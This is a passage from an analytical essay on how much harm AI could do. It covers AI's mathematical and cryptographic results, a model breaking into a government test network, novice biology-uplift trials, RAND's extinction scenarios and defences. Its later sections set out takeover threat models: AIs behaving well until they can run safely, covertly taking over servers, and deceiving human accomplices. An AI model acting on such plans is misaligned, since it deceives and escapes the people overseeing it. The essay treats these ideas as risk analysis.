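Some of AI's mathematical results plainly just saved mathematicians effort. In 2025 a team tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solution to 23, equalled it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. The gain came from working on dozens of problems at once. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians involved, told Quanta Magazine that an expert who spent enough time on any one of them might have got the same result (*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026).

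The Navier-Stokes problem, another of the seven, is harder to classify, because people already knew roughly which approach to take and AI helped them carry it out. The question is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In September OpenAI's internal model proved that they can. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the same problem for almost a year with Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had their own breakthrough in August. OpenAI had a team using a similar approach, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Buckmaster credits the basic idea of his and Alpöge's programme to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed it over several years. In November Alpöge and Buckmaster proved a stronger version. Tao describes their strategy as one of the routes that experts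 expected to work. They first compute an approximate solution numerically, then prove that an exact one lies close to it.

In another case, experts had a reason not to look. An influential 1996 paper asserted that a certain mathematical object could not exist, and AI found one. "Maybe we all would have died not knowing the answer" without AI, one researcher told Quanta Magazine. The AI may have had an insight, but the speed of its work would also explain the result. A mathematician who believes the 1996 paper would be foolish to spend two years looking for the object, while an AI that needs only a few hours can try things that will probably fail. When attempts take little enough time, they lead to discoveries that nobody would otherwise have pursued, even if each step is ordinary.

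The distinction matters less for the argument about harm than it does to mathematicians. Grace's example of a hundred thousand people making a bomb is a reason to doubt that one clever mind adds much, but it is no reason to doubt that AI doing the work of that many people for a modest sum would.

### An encryption standard that experts had reviewed

Results in cryptography can be used for harm more directly than results in number theory. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, the codes that prove who sent a message or wrote a program. It was designed to resist forgery even by future quantum computers. Experts had examined it for two years without finding a serious flaw. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halves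 the strength of HAWK's keys. Finding it took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles an attacker's work. Halving the strength from 128 bits to 64 therefore makes an attack about 18 billion billion times easier.

Comparing two years of review with 60 hours for the attack exaggerates the difference in effort, because the reviewers worked part-time and had more than a dozen other candidates to examine. The $100,000 cost is a better guide. It would pay a specialist for perhaps six months, and one who spent all that time on HAWK might have found the same weakness. But cryptographers make their reputations by breaking schemes like this, so many capable people had a strong reason to look for the weakness and still missed it. The attack is therefore better evidence of unusual ability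 than most of OpenAI's 372 results, some of which may concern problems that few people had tried.

### Different models against the same network

The simplest way to separate ability from access is to hold access fixed and change the AI. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, nearly did this with the hardest simulated company network it has built. The network is hardened, and its designers planted no way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised it. On 1 December 2026 the institute reported that two later models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had compromised it without human help in every run they completed.

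The network was the same each time, so the later models' success must come mainly from the models themselves. A later model has usually been trained on more recent security research, which gives it better information as well as more ability. But both Astra models also did original security research during the test, which they could not have obtained from existing work. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, about what a security consultant charges for an hour or so, so high spending does not explain its success. Persistence could still be part of the explanation, because a model that can work for longer without losing track of its task is more capable in practice.

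The task was easier than a real attack because the models ran without their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. A company with alert staff might have noticed and expelled them. The test also compared the models only with each other, so a skilled human team might have got in too. The test is strong evidence that the same access can lead to different results, but it does not establish that the models are superhuman at this work.

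In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. Within eight months, models had beaten the hardest one.

### Where answers take longer to check

Mathematics, codebreaking and network attacks all give quick and reliable feedback. Lean rejects a faulty proof, a forged signature passes or fails, and an intruder can tell when it has gained control. AI companies can also train models on this feedback automatically. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything with a definite test, which he says includes improving AI. But Williams raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence does not extend far beyond abstract fields, and that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

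Laboratory biology lies between these cases because its tests are definite but slow. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. People usually use specialised biology models to design proteins. In laboratory tests, some proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to each of the five chosen targets. About 11 per cent of the designs worked.

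A failure rate of 89 per cent would hardly matter in mathematics, where a computer can discard bad proofs at almost no cost. In biology, someone has to make and test each protein, which is still affordable when a laboratory can test many designs together. If each design has an independent 11 per cent chance of binding to its target, a batch of 20 has about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one that binds. A protein that binds may still be toxic or break down in the body, and testing for these problems is slower and much more expensive.

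The protein result also differs from the proofs and HAWK because people with the right software could already design proteins that bind. Some of that software helped GPT-6.2 by supplying sequences and selecting which candidates to test. The result gives Breadth more modest support, because it shows that models built for general use can do useful work in a field where they cannot check their own answers. None of these results comes from strategy or negotiation, where there may be no agreed test, and the case for Breadth is weakest there.

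### What people can do with a result they do not understand

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must give people insight, and that 17 million lines of code do not. Buzzard says of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". People are using AI to help find out why. Within two days of the announcement, Rubinstein had used three companies' models to draft a 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It reduces the argument to thirteen statements in more familiar terms, but does not fully prove any of them.

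De Toffoli and Duede may be right about what mathematics is for, but people don't need to understand a result to gain power from it. For example, an attacker can use a forged signature without knowing why the forgery works.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most famous of these results but the least useful by this standard. Mathematicians already believed the hypothesis and had written hundreds of papers on what would follow from it, so the proof gives nobody much new power over the world. The attack on HAWK was a new means of action, as Power requires, but a narrow one, because nobody had yet deployed HAWK. Its discoverers published the weakness, and the designers withdrew the scheme before anyone came to rely on it. People who doubt the Gap premise expect such discoveries to be handled this way, but this one was because the company with the best model was looking for flaws in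 order to report them.

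## How much harm equal access allows, and how much greater ability adds

Suppose that equal access means AI never invents a weapon and has only those that people have already built or know how to build. These include more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, so AI could do great harm even if it were limited to existing technology.

### Whether existing weapons could kill everyone

RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, looked for this limit in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a report from May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely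 spread. They tried to disprove this by examining scenarios involving nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count a disaster that left enough survivors to rebuild.

If an AI launched every nuclear warhead in the world, hundreds of millions or billions of people might die, but probably not everyone. The fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland.

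Pathogens were harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. RAND thought engineered diseases could come closer to killing everyone they reached. But isolated communities would cut themselves off, and an AI would have to find them after most of the people who run power stations and data centres had died. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction and did not rule it out.

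The clearest threat RAND found was extreme global warming. Ordinary warming would leave some places habitable, so it would not kill everyone. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. RAND calls this a potential falsification of its hypothesis, but says it is unclear what AI would contribute.

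RAND concluded that in all three scenarios, an AI would fail unless it had four things: the goal of causing extinction, control over the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and a way to keep running without people. The goal is a matter of motivation, while control and independence are forms of power that a very capable AI might not have. Only persuasion and deception depend mainly on capability.

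Extinction is a much more extreme outcome than most people have in mind when they worry about catastrophe, and an attacker could take control without causing it. France surrendered to Germany in 1940 after losing fewer than 100,000 soldiers from a population of about 40 million. The report also notes that an attacker could combine methods. A pathogen would not have to kill more than 99 per cent of people if nuclear weapons then hit the places where the survivors had gathered.

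Schneier may be right to put AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war, but risks in that category include the collapse of civilisation. People have had weapons capable of this for decades without destroying themselves, partly because those who control the weapons have good reasons not to use them. Equal access to AI would be much less reassuring if AI changed who could use those weapons.

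### Access without skill

Few people have both the ability to cause mass death and the wish to do it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks that people with the ability may even be less likely to have the wish. Someone who could make a biological weapon is probably disciplined, with a doctorate and a promising career to lose. Amodei fears that AI would give this person's skill to someone who wants to cause mass death but lacks the ability.

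Some invented numbers show how much harm equal access could allow. Suppose that one person in a million would like to cause a massacre and one in 100,000 would know how. If the two are unrelated, a world of eight billion people contains 8,000 with the wish and, on average, 0.08 with both the wish and the skill. If AI gave everyone the skill, 8,000 people would have both, 100,000 times as many, without any new weapon or any knowledge that experts lacked. This is possible because equal access means access equal to that of humanity as a whole, and most individuals can't draw on what the best experts can do.

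*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI lends people this kind of skill. In the trial, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, working alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus. The researchers gave 77 of them, chosen at random, the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025 without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

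Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core tasks. Only nine of the 153 people succeeded, even though they all had the same equipment and could look up published methods. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling living cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

The AI models did not seem to lack knowledge. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026), novices worked on biology problems that needed only a computer, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. The novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison.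 The help that AI gives with computer-based problems therefore largely disappeared in laboratory work.

But the trial is weak evidence that AI gave no help. Forecasters had expected 12 per cent of people to succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it. Far fewer succeeded, so even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

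The novices were held back by wrong advice from the models as well as by their own clumsiness. Researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio later read the novices' conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that the models often made mistakes, several of which models from 2026 no longer make. A new trial might therefore find a larger effect. However, the novices did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would have been serious obstacles for a real attacker.

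The trial tested whether AI could make an unskilled person skilled. It did not test what AI could do if it worked through experienced staff or robots, or what a very large number of AIs could do together.

### Human-level AI in large numbers

Holden Karnofsky argues that AI would not have to be superhuman to threaten civilisation. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, he imagines an AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, but no better. Training such a system takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so whoever trained it could use the same chips to run an enormous number of copies.

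Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. With as many operations as training took, the developer could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (more than 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more chips, or find ways to run more copies on the chips they had.

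Those figures were for a system in about 2036. To redo the calculation for a large model of today, suppose that training takes 10²⁶ operations. Suppose also that the model uses 100 billion of its internal numbers, or parameters, to produce each token (a word or part of a word). Each parameter requires about two operations, so a token takes 2 × 10¹¹. At 10 tokens a second, and with 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, the number of copies that could run for a year is

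$$\frac{10^{26}}{2\times10^{11}\times10\times3.15\times10^{7}}\approx 1.6\times10^{6}$$

or about 1.6 million. Training takes 10,000 times less computation than Karnofsky assumed, but running a copy takes only 50 times less, so there are about 200 times fewer copies.

The estimate is rough, because AI companies rarely disclose the size of their models. If a model used five times as many parameters per token, only about 320,000 copies could run. Copies that kept long documents in working memory would also cost more to run. But the number could also be higher, because a company can use more chips than it needed for one training run, and the cost of running AI is falling. If it falls fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues conservatively expect, the same budget would pay for about 400 million copies in four years.

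Copies don't sleep, so 1.6 million of them work as many hours in a year as about seven million full-time employees. That would be enough to answer Grace's point about the hundred thousand workers who built the atomic bomb, provided that the copies can do the work. Today's models can't replace a person at every remote job, so 1.6 million copies are not yet equivalent to 1.6 million people.

Amodei describes a population like Karnofsky's, but much more capable. Each AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Millions of copies would work at 10 to 100 times human speed, either separately or together, like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei suggests thinking of them as a new country of 50 million people and asking what a national security adviser would say about it. At 10 tokens a second, a copy already writes roughly ten times as fast as most people type,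 so the calculation for today's models gives numbers near the bottom of Amodei's range, though it doesn't measure whether the copies would be geniuses. Running copies faster also means running fewer of them, because the chips that run 1.6 million copies at 10 tokens a second could run only about 160,000 at 100.

Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes that people might not be able to stop an AI revolt by turning the computers off, because AIs planning one could behave well until they had somewhere safe to run. They might get people to rent property for them, or take over a company's servers while appearing to do the company's work. Karnofsky compares this to a revolution, in which people may seem peaceful until they see a chance to win. To suggest that AIs could be dangerous without bodies, he asks how safe we would feel if a population the size of ours, on another planet, were trying to bring down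 civilisation over the internet.

These answers depend on the AIs acting together. If a million copies work for a thousand owners who want different things, many of them will be protecting people from the others. Karnofsky accepts that a balance of power is a reasonable hope in general, but thinks it fails if AIs share goals that people do not. Amodei argues that they might, because most AI companies use similar training methods and many products may come from the same few models, so a flaw in one could be present in most of the others. Whether AIs would unite against people depends on what they want. The copies could also be dangerous without rebelling if a single government or company controlled them all.

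Karnofsky's argument shows that the danger does not depend on AI becoming superintelligent. A population of human-level AI researchers could eventually invent new weapons, as people have, though superhuman AI might move beyond existing technology sooner.

### What superhuman ability would add

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone on Earth. Their argument is partly about what goals such a system would have, and partly that people would lose any conflict with it, even though nobody can predict how. An amateur playing a leading chess program can be sure of losing but can't predict all of the program's moves, because anyone who could would play as well as the program.

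Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* explains how a plan could surprise even people who had seen it. If people in the thirteenth century had seen the correct design for an air conditioner, they could not have worked out why cold air would come out of it, because the design relies on physical laws they did not know. An AI that understood some part of nature better than people do might likewise build something whose purpose they could not recognise.

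The chess comparison leaves out how much a player's starting position matters. A strong program can give a beginner an extra queen and still win, but it can't win with only a king, because a lone king cannot give checkmate. An AI also starts with whatever computers, money and connections people have given it. Greater ability lets it use these resources better and may help it get others, but some positions are too weak to win from, however skilled the player. The comparison also holds only if greater skill can improve the odds of winning as much in conflict as in chess. If chance decides much of what happens in a war, even the best strategist will sometimes lose.

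One of the main advantages people have over human attackers is knowing what to guard against, and new technology would weaken it. Customs officers look for known dangerous materials, and security software looks for known kinds of attack. During the Second World War, the Allies read German messages because Germany kept trusting its Enigma cipher machines after the cipher had been broken. German officers had investigated possible leaks and decided that the cipher was safe. The Allies' advantage came from an insight that Germany thought was practically impossible, but using it took thousands of staff, specially built machines and captured documents.

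In software and mathematics, AI has already found weaknesses that experts missed, as in the attack on HAWK, and newer models have broken into a test network that an earlier one could not. There is no comparable evidence of AI designing a physical weapon that people could not have designed. A new weapon would also have to be built before anyone could use it, while a new attack on software may be usable at once.

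Thinking faster would help even if the thoughts were no better. If a government takes three days to agree on its response to an attack, an AI that works ten times faster gets the equivalent of a month to prepare its next step. At 100 times human speed, it gets almost a year. Faster thinking is most useful in a conflict over computer networks, where both sides can act in seconds, and least useful when the next step is physical, since a ship takes just as long to cross an ocean however fast its owner thinks.

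Evidence for better strategy is harder to find. AI does about as well as trained people at forecasting and better than professionals at changing opinions through text, but neither result shows that it could plan a campaign against determined opponents. Bostrom's list of "cognitive superpowers", which Karnofsky summarises, includes planning so well that an AI would never try a takeover that people could detect and stop. Planning that well requires knowing a great deal about what people will notice. An AI could improve its chances by preparing several plans and waiting, but it could not safely test most of them in advance.

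### Factories, experiments and accomplices

If "unbounded" harm only means harm that today's technology does not limit, several other limits remain. One is how fast factories could turn an AI's design into a large number of weapons. Suppose an AI controlled a thousandth of the world's industry and used all of its output to build more factories. If its capacity doubled every year, it would match today's whole industry in about ten years, since ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. If it doubled every month, this would take about ten months. So the need for factories may delay the harm without reducing how much an AI could eventually do. The delay is still valuable, because large factories are hard to hide and people could respond while the AI was building them.

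The same is true of materials. RAND's climate scenario needs a few hundred million tonnes of gas but no new science. Making that much gas would take an industry a tenth the size of the plastics industry most of a decade, and inspectors could notice the factories, their purchases or the gas itself. A superhuman AI might find something that worked in much smaller amounts, which is why Cold Takes lists weapons that are quick and cheap to build among the things superintelligence might bring. Nobody knows whether any such weapon remains to be discovered.

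Experiments also cause delay, because many discoveries require data that no one has collected yet. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory. Choosing the right experiment is also difficult. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects in drug discovery and genomics, asked them what to do next, and graded each answer on about 20 points based on what the laboratory had decided.

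The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria. Models were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. Gamow Labs, which ran the test, has an interest in improving such systems. An answer that differs from the laboratory's may also be good, so the test could underrate a model with better judgement than the scientists. Even so, the test gives no sign that today's AI could replace years of experiments with a few well-chosen ones.

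An AI without robots also needs people to do physical work for it. It could pay them, deceive them or divide a task so that no one saw its purpose. The risk of exposure grows with the number of helpers. If each helper has a 2 per cent chance of noticing something and reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 18 per cent with ten helpers and 64 per cent with 50. An AI that was better at deception could reduce the risk from each helper, but a plan that needed hundreds of people might still fail.

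Robots would reduce the need for accomplices. RAND warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries", though it says that properly applying existing safety practices for computer-controlled machines could reduce the danger. Amodei points out that people already do much of their work for someone they have never met. That makes accomplices easier to find, but they still have to do the work, and some will ask questions.

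Physical obstacles thus limit how fast an AI could cause harm and how easily it could keep its preparations secret, but they do not limit the harm to what people can do today. Most of these obstacles would only delay the harm if the AI had enough time and defenders did not stop it.

### Defenders with comparable AI

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call for resilience, which means preparing society for harm from many sources instead of relying on control over who has powerful AI. Their example is a fraudulent email. An AI that writes a persuasive message often can't tell whether it is for marketing or for theft, so training it to refuse will either block honest users or miss many dishonest ones. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff work no matter who or what wrote the message. Limits on dangerous materials and equipment also protect against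 bioterrorists whether or not they have AI.

AI also makes these defences stronger. A company can use it to search its own programs for flaws before attackers do, and can see parts of its systems that attackers cannot. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think defenders should have wide access to powerful AI. Restricting it to a few companies would leave many services relying on the same models, so one flaw could affect them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Narayanan and Kapoor would also give each AI system access only to what its task requires, to limit its power without limiting its capability.

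Some resilience measures reduce the damage from a superhuman attacker even if nobody foresees the attack. Cleaner indoor air reduces the spread of any airborne disease, including one that nobody has seen before. Operators who can run a power grid by hand can restore it without knowing how the attacker got into the software. Food stores and spare parts help after almost any disaster. However, an intelligent opponent could learn about these measures and plan around them.

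An equally good AI would help the defenders more if it missed the same flaws as the attackers' AI. Suppose the electricity grid's control software has 100 flaws, and each side has an AI that finds 90 of them. If the two systems miss flaws independently, the defenders leave ten unfixed and the attackers find about nine of those. If both sides use the same AI, it will probably miss nearly the same flaws for each, and the attackers may find only flaws that the defenders have already fixed. Equal ability is therefore not always enough to keep attackers out, and a mixture of different AI systems would protect the grid better than one.

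Defenders also need time to act on what they find. Engineers may need weeks to test a repair and install it across a national grid, while an attack might take minutes. In biology the difference could be larger, because a disease can spread around the world before factories have made enough vaccine. Amodei worries that in areas where attack is easier than defence, even a small number of hostile AIs could do great harm despite the presence of many good ones. The balance between attack and defence varies by field, so protecting software successfully would not show that people were safe from pathogens.

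Narayanan and Kapoor's case also relies on AI spreading slowly through the economy. Factories, for example, took almost 40 years to gain much from electric power because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Slow adoption gives institutions time to adapt to new uses of AI. But a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay grants that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. If attackers move first, slow adoption is a danger, because criminals may have new tools before hospitals and electricity companies have updated their defences.

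The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, objects more generally in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects recursive self-improvement within two to ten years to produce AI so capable that arguments about what AI cannot do will no longer matter. It also denies that people can keep such systems safe by controlling them without making their goals safe. This objection is only as strong as the case for rapid self-improvement, which remains uncertain. But if one developer gained a lead of even a few months during very fast progress, other people's AI might no longer be comparable, and the defence that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would be weakest when people most needed it.

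The essay explicitly leaves out military AI. This is reasonable for an essay about the economy, but it means its case for resilience does not cover states that use AI against each other. A state can supply the factories, laboratories and staff that an AI acting alone would lack, and it can keep its work secret by law. Many of the limits on harm are therefore weaker for an AI backed by a government.

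The main limits differ according to how capable the AI is and how many copies are running:

| AI | What it adds | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level, few copies | The work of a small skilled group, available to people who lack those skills | Existing defences, and the need for materials and practical skill. The limit weakens if the AI can get enough computing power to make many more copies. |
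| Human-level, many copies | The work of a very large organisation, at low cost | The supply of chips, people's ability to shut them down, and whether the copies work together. New weapons would still take research and time. |
| Superhuman, few copies | Methods and plans that people may not foresee | The labour, experiments and factories needed to use them, and defenders with comparable AI. An attack that needs only software avoids most of the physical limits. |
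| Superhuman, many copies | New methods, with enough labour to develop many of them at once | Physics, energy, materials and building time, and equally capable AI on the defenders' side. Today's technology is no longer a limit. |
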